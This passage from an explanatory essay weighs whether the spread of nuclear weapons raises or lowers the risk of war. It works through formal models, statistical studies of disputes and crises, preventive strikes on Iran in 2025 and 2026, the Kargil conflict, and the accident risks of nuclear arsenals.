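Waltz's third premise is that the states most likely to alarm outsiders would be careful too. He cited Idi Amin of Uganda, who stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who accepted mediation after Libya and Egypt bombed and raided each other in 1977. Waltz wrote that rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule. He expected weak states to use nuclear weapons only if their survival was at stake. He also thought their threats would be more believable than those of strong states, because a weak state could lose everything quickly in a conventional war.

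But neither Amin nor Gaddafi had nuclear weapons. Their behaviour shows that weak rulers back down when a stronger opponent threatens them, though having a bomb might make them less afraid of such threats. The National Interest cites the Soviet Union as a counterexample, because its foreign policy hardened soon after its first nuclear test in 1949.

The same review quotes Waltz's view that if Iraq had possessed a few nuclear bombs when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States might have had to respond with only an embargo. That would have avoided a war between Iraq and the United States but left Kuwait under occupation. Nuclear weapons could therefore prevent wars between the states that have them while making it safer for those states to attack states without them.

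Part of Waltz's case is also out of date. Three of the six reasons in his conclusion concerned the two superpowers, and he expected the world to remain bipolar for a long time. His confidence that local nuclear crises would not draw in the great powers depended partly on bipolarity, though his argument from fear does not.

### Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model

If nuclear weapons restrain states only when both sides have them, the most dangerous pairs are those in which only one side does. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) built a model on this idea in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*. They assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear when only one state has nuclear weapons, but that fear of retaliation makes this unlikely when both do. A conflict between two states without nuclear weapons cannot turn nuclear.

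If *n* of the world's *N* states have nuclear weapons, each of them forms a mixed pair with each of the *N* − *n* states that do not. The number of mixed pairs is therefore:

*n*(*N* − *n*)

The number of pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons rises at first, peaks when half of all states have them, and falls to zero when all do. In a world of ten states, there are 9 such pairs with one nuclear state, 25 with five, 9 with nine and none with ten.

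The fall to zero depends on treating nuclear pairs as completely safe. Suppose instead that a nuclear pair carries *k* times the nuclear risk of a mixed pair. The total risk, measured in units of the risk in one mixed pair, is then:

*n*(*N* − *n*) + *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The table applies this formula to the ten-state world.

| Nuclear-armed states | Mixed pairs | Nuclear pairs | Total risk if *k* = 0 | Total risk if *k* = 0.5 | Total risk if *k* = 1 |
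|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 3 | 21 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 31.5 | 42 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 9 | 27 | 45 |
| 10 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | 45 |

If a pair of nuclear states is half as dangerous as a pair with only one nuclear state, the total danger peaks after more states have acquired nuclear weapons, and a world in which every state has them is two and a half times as dangerous as a world with one nuclear state. If the two kinds of pair are equally dangerous, the total danger never falls as more states acquire nuclear weapons.

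With 193 states, nine of them nuclear, there are 9 × 184 = 1,656 mixed pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons. A tenth nuclear state would turn its nine mixed pairs into nuclear pairs but form new mixed pairs with the 183 states still without nuclear weapons, a net increase of 174 mixed pairs. The number of mixed pairs would rise until about 96 states had nuclear weapons, and it would not drop below today's level until 185 did.

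If all pairs of the same kind are equally dangerous, a tenth nuclear state therefore raises the total whatever the value of *k*. The increase is 10.5 per cent if nuclear pairs are perfectly safe, 10.8 per cent if they are as dangerous as mixed pairs, and 20 per cent if they are a hundred times as dangerous. The model is nevertheless known as an argument for some proliferation.

Not all pairs of states are serious rivals, and counting only those that are can reverse the result. South Korea's main enemy, North Korea, already has nuclear weapons, so a South Korean bomb would mainly turn a dangerous mixed pair into a nuclear pair, which the model treats as safer. An Iranian bomb would do the same for Iran's rivalries with Israel and the United States, but it would also create mixed pairs with Arab neighbours that have reason to fear Iran. Proliferation could be "selective" in this sense. Bueno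 de Mesquita and Riker acknowledged that proliferation has dangers, but thought that an imbalance in nuclear power might be more dangerous.

History is little help in estimating *k*. The US bombing of Japan in 1945 happened in a mixed pair, which fits the model. Since then, nuclear-armed states have fought many wars against states without nuclear weapons, including in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and have not used the bomb even when they were losing. Nuclear pairs have fought far less often. A nuclear war between two armed states could be much more destructive because both would be firing, so nuclear pairs would count for more in a measure of expected deaths than in a measure of probability.

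### Why theory cannot settle the direction

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito also studied the question formally in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981). In *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996), they later argued that a model has to predict how much an additional nuclear power changes each state's likelihood of starting a deliberate nuclear war, not just whether it raises or lowers it, and that most models in economics and political science cannot do this.

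Suppose each of nine nuclear states has the same small yearly probability of starting a nuclear war, and the arrival of a tenth makes them more cautious, so that all ten share a lower probability. The total risk is roughly the number of states multiplied by the probability for each, so it falls only if that probability drops by more than 10%.

| Fall in each state's probability | Change in the total, from nine states to ten |
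|---|---|
| 5% | +5.6% |
| 10% | 0% |
| 15% | −5.6% |

Waltz's reasoning implies that the probability of war will fall, but it gives no reason to expect 15 per cent rather than 5. The argument from pairs has the same weakness, so neither side can show by logic alone whether the total risk rises or falls.

Brito and Intriligator also thought that an accident or other inadvertent behaviour was the most likely way for proliferation to lead to nuclear war. If they are right, greater caution helps less than Waltz supposed. For example, the yearly risk with nine nuclear states might be 0.2 per cent for deliberate war and 0.5 per cent for accidents. If a tenth state cut the deliberate risk by 5.6 per cent but raised the accident risk in proportion to the number of arsenals, the total would rise from 0.70 to 0.74 per cent.

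### The dangerous years before the first bomb

Comparing a world of nine nuclear states with a world of ten leaves out the transition between them. A state that is close to a bomb frightens its enemies but cannot yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they have a reason to attack before it can. Such an attack would be preventive war, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger rather than to pre-empt an imminent attack. In *The Third Nuclear Age*, Rose (2026) considers this transition the most dangerous phase of proliferation.

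Waltz recognised that states might be tempted to launch preventive strikes on a rival's nuclear programme, but thought they would gain little. Early in a programme, the attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation, but the victim can rebuild, so the attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy the country. Later, the attacker cannot be sure that the victim doesn't already have a bomb. Waltz judged that Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 had made Arab states more determined to build nuclear weapons and would make them more secretive.

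Governments have nevertheless attacked nuclear programmes repeatedly. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons between 1941 and about 2012. Many took place during wars that had other causes. Allied forces raided a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Israel's attacks on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor were not part of a wider war.

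There were also several near misses. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. The United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme in 1994. In the early 1960s, US officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear facilities to stop its programme. That would have been a nuclear attack in a mixed pair, caused by an attempt to prevent proliferation.

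Waltz found it hard to imagine a preventive strike on a state that already had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann replies that the Soviet Union seriously considered one against China in 1969, five years after China's first test. But the Soviet Union did not attack, so the case also supports the view that even a small arsenal makes an enemy hesitate.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them. Fuhrmann adds that a history of violent conflict and an authoritarian government in the target state both raise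 the danger of an attack. Outsiders also most want to stop proliferation in these cases, so a slow spread of nuclear weapons through hostile regions could involve repeated wars.

For a long time, attacks on nuclear facilities outside wider wars caused little harm. Eleven people died at Osirak, and few governments condemned the raid on Syria's reactor. The attacks on Iran have since been much more violent.

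### Iran in 2025 and 2026

For two decades Iran pursued hedging, developing the ability to build a nuclear bomb quickly without building one. By October 2023 it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). Its officials hoped this ability would itself deter an attack. During the regional war that followed, they threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines.

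The same article finds that the strategy seemed to work at first. Iran's nuclear progress apparently helped dissuade the United States from responding more forcefully to attacks by Iranian-backed groups. But as Israel weakened Iran's allies and exposed the limits of its missiles and air defences during 2024, Iranian leaders came to see the programme as a target they had to protect. They quietly moved closer to a weapon while trying to reduce tensions. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed the nuclear sites.

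The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes, theoretically enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further, according to Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* notes that US intelligence had consistently judged that Iran was not building a weapon, and argues that the attack made an eventual Iranian bomb more likely. Eisenstadt (2025) is more favourable in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*. He calls the strikes a major gamble, but says they upended a dangerous status quo in which Iran was accumulating enriched uranium, resuming weapons-related research and expanding its missile force. He thinks they could strengthen both Iranians who favour continued hedging and those who favour a bomb.

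On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran and hit the nuclear sites again. A memorandum in June called for an end to the fighting, but the United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July before turning to economic pressure, according to TASS's *US waiting for Iran’s next move on ending war*. In early December Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed to ships without its permission, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. President Trump said renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

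The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argued in February that the second campaign was hitting a programme the first had already largely neutralised. But the uranium may well have survived both campaigns. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that inspectors have noticed regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where they believe Iran stores the uranium. They cannot check, because Iran refuses to admit them to the bombed sites until the war ends permanently, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN inspectors not allowed to visit damaged nuclear sites*.

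Waltz's judgement that preventive strikes achieve little without repetition or occupation looks sound so far. His argument could also explain the attacks on Iran, which had not yet acquired the weapons that might have deterred them. But a state has to go through the period when it is most likely to be attacked before an arsenal can protect it, and any estimate of the benefits of proliferation has to include that risk. Suppose the transition carries a 20 per cent chance of war, and the finished arsenal then lowers the yearly risk of war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected reduction in wars would take 20 years to make up for the danger of the transition, and there would be no reduction if an attack stopped the programme.

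Other governments may conclude from Iran's experience that hedging is too dangerous and that a state should either stay well away from the bomb or build one quickly and in secret. Secrecy would make a programme harder to destroy, but rivals would have to guess how far it had got, and some might attack a state that had no intention of building a bomb.

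## What the record of disputes and crises shows

Theory does not settle how much more cautious nuclear weapons make governments, so political scientists have tried to measure the effect by comparing states with and without the bomb in records of past disputes, crises and wars. Several studies find that states hold back from attacking a nuclear-armed opponent. Researchers have a much harder time establishing whether two nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight each other, because few such pairs have ever been hostile.

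### How the studies compare pairs of states

Most of the studies use a table with one row for each pair of states in each year, or "pair-year". The row for India and Pakistan in 1999, for example, contains the number of nuclear-armed states in the pair, the worst conflict between them that year, and other factors that affect the chance of conflict, such as the distance between their capitals. A militarised dispute is a threat, display or use of military force, and studies usually count a conflict as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. Researchers use regression to compare pairs in which both states, one state or neither has nuclear weapons. Regression estimates how the outcome changes with one factor when the others stay the same. Other studies use one row for each international crisis and examine how violent it became.

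In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) compiled yearly data on pairs of countries, covering 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. Their conflict score is 0 for a pair in a year without a dispute and rises with the level of force and the number of deaths.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state nuclear-armed | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
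| Mixed | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

There are 44 nuclear pairs rather than today's 36, probably because South Africa formed eight before it disarmed.

On average, nuclear pairs had 25 times as much conflict as pairs without nuclear weapons, but the weapons didn't necessarily cause the difference. Most pairs without the bomb are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. Among the 44 nuclear pairs, five (India–Pakistan, US–Russia, US–China, Russia–China and US–Pakistan) account for about 86 per cent of the total conflict score, and 25 had no conflict. A regression can adjust for distance, alliances and military strength, but we still can't learn much from Tanzania and Turkey about how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons.

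### No wars in 805 pair-years

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states from across the international system. The study found that disputes and war were more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons, but that the odds of war dropped steeply when both did. This seemed to strongly support Waltz's view that nuclear weapons keep the peace.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, using methods they considered more appropriate than Rauchhaus's. Rauchhaus's earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Bell and Miller used Rauchhaus's data and code to trace that estimate to a computational error.

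The answer depends heavily on method because wars are rare and the data include few nuclear pair-years. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) counts no wars in the 805 nuclear pair-years in Rauchhaus's data and 62 in the other 454,814, or about one every 7,300 pair-years. If nuclear weapons made no difference to that rate, 805 pair-years would produce 0.11 wars on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 90 per cent. If nuclear pairs were ten times as prone to war as other pairs, the chance of seeing none would still be one in three.

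Standard regression methods for yes-or-no outcomes give no finite estimate when a category contains no wars, because the best fit is an infinitely strong effect. Many political scientists use a correction called Firth's method, which in the simplest case adds half an observation to each cell of the table. Half a war makes almost no difference to the 62 in the other pairs, but it raises the nuclear pairs from no wars to half a war in 806 pair-years. The correction thus reverses the direction of the effect, making nuclear pairs appear about 4.5 times as prone to war as the others (Beiser-McGrath, using rounded figures, says six times).

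Beiser-McGrath recommends a different correction, which starts by assuming that the effect is probably small and could be positive or negative. The corrected estimate keeps the direction that the data favour. In a similar test of whether economic sanctions lead to war, the result mostly reproduced the starting assumption because the data contained so little information.

For the same reason, Bell and Miller's result is not evidence that nuclear weapons fail to prevent war. If nuclear weapons had made war between their owners impossible, the data would still show no wars in 805 pair-years, and that number would be just as unremarkable. Bell and Miller also point out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other. Most are far apart, and a conventional war between great powers would be extremely destructive. Any study that compares nuclear pairs with the rest of the world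 has to separate these reasons from the effect of nuclear weapons.

### Who attacks whom

Mixed pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons, are far more numerous, so the data provide more evidence about them. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these pairs but, unlike Rauchhaus, did not find more war. One possible explanation for the low-level conflict is that nuclear weapons protect their owner, allowing it to attack stronger neighbours it used to fear. Bell and Miller found little support for this and thought it more plausible that newly nuclear-armed states widen their interests and get into disputes with states they had not fought before. By their reasoning, a nuclear-armed Iran would be less likely to step up conflict with Israel, the United States or Saudi Arabia than to start disputes with new opponents in the Gulf.

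Suh (2023) reanalysed this evidence in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* and found that Bell and Miller's result depended on including every pair of states and pooling them. Pooling treats all pairs as comparable once the regression has adjusted for the factors it measures. But the United States differs from Botswana in many ways that affect how often it uses force, and if the regression omits some of them, it may attribute their effects to nuclear weapons. When Suh handled these differences in other ways, nuclear-armed states showed no robust tendency to start more disputes, but they were consistently less likely to be the target of one.

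Crisis data show a similar pattern. In *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000, correcting for two ways the sample might be unrepresentative. Opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to use violence, but nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises, which fits the evidence that the years before a state builds its first bomb are dangerous.

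These findings suggest that a state that acquires nuclear weapons would probably face more cautious enemies, and may be safer from attack. Its neighbours without nuclear weapons may be no safer than before, and if Bell and Miller's result is right, some of them would face more trouble.

### Crises with several nuclear participants

Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, come closest to directly testing how the number of nuclear-armed states affects the risk of war. They used the International Crisis Behavior project's database of crises to compare the severity of violence with the number of participants that had nuclear weapons. Crises involving nuclear-armed states were more likely to end without violence, and war became even less likely as the number of such states involved rose. The pattern remained after they controlled for several other factors,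 including non-nuclear military capability.

Crises with three or four nuclear-armed participants led to war less often than crises with one. This is the best evidence in the crisis data against the claim that more nuclear-armed parties mean more danger. If extra participants mainly added confusion, we would expect the opposite pattern.

Even if nuclear weapons make each crisis less likely to become a war, more nuclear-armed states could still mean more wars, because the total also depends on how many crises begin. Asal and Beardsley studied only how crises ended. Suppose a region has 20 crises in a generation and 20 per cent of them become wars, making four wars. If nuclear weapons cut that share to 10 per cent, there will be two wars, but if the number of crises also rises to 50, there will be five. Beardsley and Asal later found that nuclear weapons have little effect on the number of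 crises, which makes such a large rise unlikely, but this finding doesn't cover the crises that weapons programmes may cause before a state has a weapon.

They measured war of any kind, but a nuclear war would be far worse than a conventional one. In the same invented region, the original four wars could not have turned nuclear if no state there had nuclear weapons. If each of the two remaining wars had a 5 per cent chance of turning nuclear, the region would have had two fewer wars but roughly a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear one.

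Crises are also an unrepresentative sample of confrontations. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 300 crises between 1963 and 2019, explains that when a crisis begins, general deterrence has already failed. The challenger knew roughly how strong its opponent was and went ahead anyway. Many governments would challenge a nuclear-armed opponent only if they expected to keep the crisis under control. The crises that nuclear weapons prevented are missing from the data, and those that remain may have been easier to contain from the start. If so, some of the restraint Asal and Beardsley found came from leaders' choice of which crises to enter, and a new nuclear state in a more desperate position might choose less carefully.

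Asal and Beardsley warn that their findings do not suggest that adding nuclear-armed states to a crisis can prevent war, and that the findings cannot be used to assess other risks of proliferation.

### The stability–instability paradox

Nuclear weapons could also prevent large wars while encouraging small ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this possibility in 1965, and strategists call it the stability–instability paradox. If two states both have second-strike capability, neither is likely to start a nuclear war. Each can then expect a conventional clash to stay conventional, so such clashes are less frightening and therefore more common.

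In the earlier example, a government that values a piece of territory at 1 and its cities at 100 leaves the territory alone if a border war has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the cities. If better-protected arsenals reduce that chance to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss falls from 2 to 0.2, and a border war may look worthwhile. If the government then fights one every ten years, the risk of nuclear war rises from zero to 0.02 per cent a year, even though each border war is a tenth as likely to turn nuclear as before.

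Bailo and Goldsmith draw on a 2015 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, who reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In Powell's model, using more force improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the dispute can take advantage of this by attacking on a small scale. Its stronger opponent could win an all-out conventional war but holds back because of the nuclear risk. Snyder's version instead attributes small wars to the low risk that they will turn nuclear.

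Kapur argues in *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) that if Snyder's version explains the violence between India and Pakistan, efforts to make nuclear war less likely could be dangerous because they would allow more low-level conflict. In Powell's version, however, reducing the risk of escalation would make it harder for the weaker side to rely on that risk for protection.

Statistical tests of the paradox have produced conflicting results. Rauchhaus found that nuclear pairs took more risks in less intense disputes, as the paradox predicts. Bell and Miller found little evidence of this after accounting for how much the two states had fought before they had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan were enemies for decades before either had a usable arsenal, so a study that ignores their history may attribute the effects of a much older conflict to nuclear weapons.

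Bailo and Goldsmith tried to avoid comparisons with irrelevant pairs of states by using synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial comparison case for each real one. For India and Pakistan, they took pairs with a similar amount of past conflict, none of which had two nuclear-armed states, and weighted them so that their combined record matched that of India and Pakistan before 1990, the year from which they count Pakistan as nuclear-armed. The combined record from 1990 on estimates what would have happened if the two had not both been nuclear-armed. They did the same for China and India from 1988 and for North Korea and the United States from 2006.

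India and Pakistan had more conflict than their twin, as the paradox predicts. China and India had less, and North Korea and the United States showed no clear increase, although the data ended only four years after 2006. Bailo and Goldsmith think the first two results fit Powell's model, because Pakistan is weaker than India and cares more about Kashmir, whereas neither China nor India cared much about their border dispute. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case of each kind. The India–Pakistan result also has an obvious alternative explanation, the insurgency that began in Indian-controlled Kashmir in the late 1980s, just before the comparison starts. An artificial pair made from other countries' histories cannot reproduce that insurgency.

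Studies of direct fighting may also miss much of the conflict between nuclear-armed states. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual data and found that indirect conflict was significantly more likely between pairs of nuclear-armed states. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, a podcast episode with both researchers, gives proxy wars, military assistance, covert action and cyber operations as examples. If two nuclear-armed states avoid fighting each other directly but supply opposing sides in a third country, the usual data will record them as at peace despite the deaths in that country.

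Nuclear weapons may not cause this either. The United States and Russia have money, spare weapons and interests in distant regions, so they would probably back opposing sides in other countries' wars even without nuclear weapons. Still, Atwell and Logan's finding is a good reason not to measure how peaceful nuclear pairs are by the absence of direct war. Indirect wars also give nuclear-armed rivals more chances to misread each other.

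### Kargil in 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later they were fighting in the mountains around Kargil, in Kashmir. Pakistani infiltrators had occupied positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. According to Bharati (2021), they captured an Indian patrol in the first week of May 1999 and tortured its five soldiers to death. India fought to retake the positions, but it used its air force only on its own side of the line, as The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* describes.

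The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records armed conflicts worldwide, counts more than 1,000 deaths in the Kargil conflict. Bailo and Goldsmith therefore treat Kargil as reaching the usual threshold for a war, and by that definition two nuclear-armed states have fought one. Rauchhaus's data contain no war in a nuclear pair, so Kargil is either missing from them or classified as something less than a war. Counting one war in the 805 nuclear pair-years, instead of none, would greatly change the comparison.

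| Wars counted in nuclear pairs | Yearly rate of war | Compared with other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Infinitely safer |
| Half a war, after Firth's correction | 0.062% | 4.5 times as high |
| One war, with Kargil included | 0.124% | 9 times as high |

Including Kargil reverses the comparison and makes nuclear pairs look nine times as prone to war as others. But this one war does not show that nuclear weapons make war more likely, because even if they had no effect, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one war in the number of pair-years observed for nuclear pairs.

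Historians and political scientists who have studied Kargil also disagree about why India held back. Kapur attributes India's restraint mainly to concern for world opinion, quoting India's army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders felt they needed international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that a government facing an election and an angry public would not have held back for that reason, and infers that it feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith, who describe this exchange, think the available evidence cannot settle it. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, sides with Ganguly and considers nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation for why full-scale war did not follow.

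Researchers also disagree about why Pakistan attacked. Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang argue that nuclear weapons temporarily emboldened Pakistan to pursue aims it already had, whereas War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* denies that they emboldened it at all. Kargil could therefore support Waltz, because the fighting stayed limited, or the paradox, because it happened at all. It could also support both, if nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to attack and then discouraged India from widening the war.

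India and Pakistan have fought fewer wars since 1990, but the decline could easily be luck. They fought three wars between 1947 and 1971 and, if Kargil counts, one since 1990. At the earlier rate of three wars in 43 years, the 36 years since 1990 would have produced about 2.5 on average, with a 29 per cent chance of one or none. Crises have continued. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists them in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war.

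### Few cases and no random assignment

More careful statistics can't do much about the shortage of cases. The 1,115 nuclear pair-years in Bailo and Goldsmith's data come from only 44 pairs, and successive years of the same relationship are not independent tests. If the United States and the Soviet Union were deterred in 1970, they were probably deterred for much the same reasons in 1971. Bailo and Goldsmith could use their method on only three rivalries, because the others lacked enough data from before and after both sides acquired nuclear weapons.

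None of these pairs has fought a nuclear war, so every study measures something else, and readers have to guess how that relates to nuclear risk. The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk per pair were 0.02 per cent a year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of seeing no nuclear war in 1,115 pair-years would be 80 per cent. If the risk were ten times as high, or about 7 per cent a year for today's 36 pairs together, the chance would still be 11 per cent.

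Whether a state acquires nuclear weapons also depends partly on the threats it faces. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000 and found that states receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. A simple comparison will therefore tend to find more conflict around nuclear-armed states even if the weapons did not cause it, which makes the weapons look more dangerous than they are.

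The data are also biased in the other direction. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and neither country ever built nuclear weapons. Because neither appears in the data as a nuclear-armed state, the violence that their programmes provoked is not counted against nuclear weapons. Researchers can study only those nuclear pairs in which both states got through the dangerous years before a first bomb.

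## Accidents, false alarms and unauthorised use

Inadvertent or unauthorised use can start a nuclear war that no government wanted. Brito and Intriligator thought proliferation was most likely to cause a nuclear war through mistakes, but studies of disputes and crises offer little evidence about such mistakes because they mainly record what governments chose to do.

### How the risk grows

Some failures need no enemy. Suppose each nuclear-armed state has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of an accidental nuclear explosion or an unauthorised launch, and that the risks are equal and independent. Over *t* years, *n* states have *nt* yearly chances to fail, so the earlier formula for at least one event becomes:

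1 − (1 − 0.001)^(*nt*)

Over 50 years, the risk is 36 per cent with nine states, 39 per cent with ten and 53 per cent with fifteen. The yearly risk rises in proportion to the number of arsenals, so it grows more slowly than the number of pairs of states. Many of these failures would not lead to war. For example, an accidental explosion on a state's own territory could kill many people nearby, but it would start a war only if someone mistook it for an attack.

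Nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of about 500 years, with no known accidental nuclear explosion or unauthorised nuclear launch. The chance of no such event in that time would be about 60 per cent if the risk were 0.1 per cent per state per year, but less than 1 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent. The illustrative figure of 0.1 per cent is therefore plausible, but so is a much lower one.

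Some real arsenals are safer than others. If the tenth state were three times as accident-prone as each of the others, the 50-year risk would be 45 per cent instead of 39. If it were one-fifth as accident-prone, the risk would be 37 per cent.

The risks are not independent either, because nuclear-armed states use similar technology and nobody knows how safe it is. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent in every state or 0.19 per cent in every state. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the 50-year risk is 31 per cent with nine states and 42 per cent with fifteen. The six extra states add less than before. They add little if the technology is safe, and if it is dangerous, a failure is already more likely than not with nine states.

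The risk from false alarms depends on states' rivalries as well as their arsenals. If a French radar showed missiles rising from Britain, French officers would look for a fault in the radar. They would find it harder to dismiss missiles rising from Russia. A new nuclear-armed state therefore adds to this risk mainly through its rivalries, as it does to the risk of deliberate war.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, calculate the yearly rate of nuclear war by false alarm by multiplying the rate at which a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack by the chance that it then launches. Tension between states increases both. If a crisis triples both, the risk rises ninefold, so a new rivalry with frequent crises could add far more risk than one with few.

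### Why careful organisations still have accidents

Waltz expected new nuclear states to take good care of their weapons, because an accidental launch could bring retaliation. Sagan (2003), in *More Will Be Worse*, replied that Waltz had assumed that real states will do what rational states should. The large organisations that control nuclear weapons work by fixed routines, notice only some of what goes wrong, and contain units with interests of their own. Sagan took most of his evidence from the United States because its professional military and strong civilian control should make it a hard case for his theory. If it had serious safety problems, other nuclear states would probably have worse ones.

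Sagan built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied technologies such as nuclear power plants and oil tankers. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little slack to correct a mistake. Large nuclear arsenals have both properties, because they contain many interacting parts and are built to act quickly so that they can retaliate under attack.

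Backup devices can help less than they seem to. If two alarms each fail once in 100 times, independently of each other, both fail together once in 10,000. But if a shared fault also disables both once in 1,000 times, they fail together about once in 900. A backup can also create a new danger. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber circling over the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one had exploded, the blast would have destroyed the radar and looked like an attack. A B-52 did crash near Thule in January 1968, but without a nuclear explosion.

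Organisations also learn less from accidents than they could. Senior officers can protect themselves by blaming operators, so operators have a reason to hide mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so they could launch them on their own. According to Sagan, someone altered the evidence before the investigation, and higher authorities never learned what the officers had done.

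Perrow's theory helps explain why accidents happen and gives good reason to doubt that any state can reduce the risk to zero. It provides no basis for estimating how often they will happen, since it is consistent with a serious accident every 50 years or every 5,000.

### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons always to work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. Specialists call the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma.

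Suppose that in a crisis each officer has a 10 per cent chance of firing without a valid order and a 10 per cent chance of failing to fire when ordered. If a launch requires two officers, the chance of a wrongful launch falls to 1 per cent, but the chance that a valid order fails rises to 19 per cent. If either officer can launch alone, the two figures are reversed. Better training can reduce both risks, but changing the number of officers required reduces one risk and increases the other.

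A state with hundreds of warheads can accept some failures because the rest would still be enough to retaliate. A new nuclear state with ten warheads can accept fewer, and it may also fear that an enemy will kill its leaders before they can give an order. Both are reasons to assemble weapons in advance and to let local commanders use them.

In 1990 and 1991, Saddam Hussein similarly authorised senior Iraqi officers to fire 25 missiles with biological warheads, along with 50 chemical warheads, if they believed Baghdad had come under nuclear attack. Losing all communication with the capital could have been enough to convince them. On 28 January 1991, US bombs blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington whether it was nuclear. An Iraqi commander out of contact with Baghdad could have wondered the same thing.

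Sagan expected new arsenals to be riskier for other reasons too. The superpowers had many hours to check a warning at the start of the Cold War, and gained years of experience before that time fell below ten minutes. India and Pakistan share a border, so they have had only minutes from the start. Poor states may build cruder weapons. United Nations inspectors judged the design of Iraq's unfinished bomb so unstable that a rifle bullet could have set it off. Secret programmes get little outside scrutiny, and a state that cannot test its weapons openly will find it harder to make them safe.

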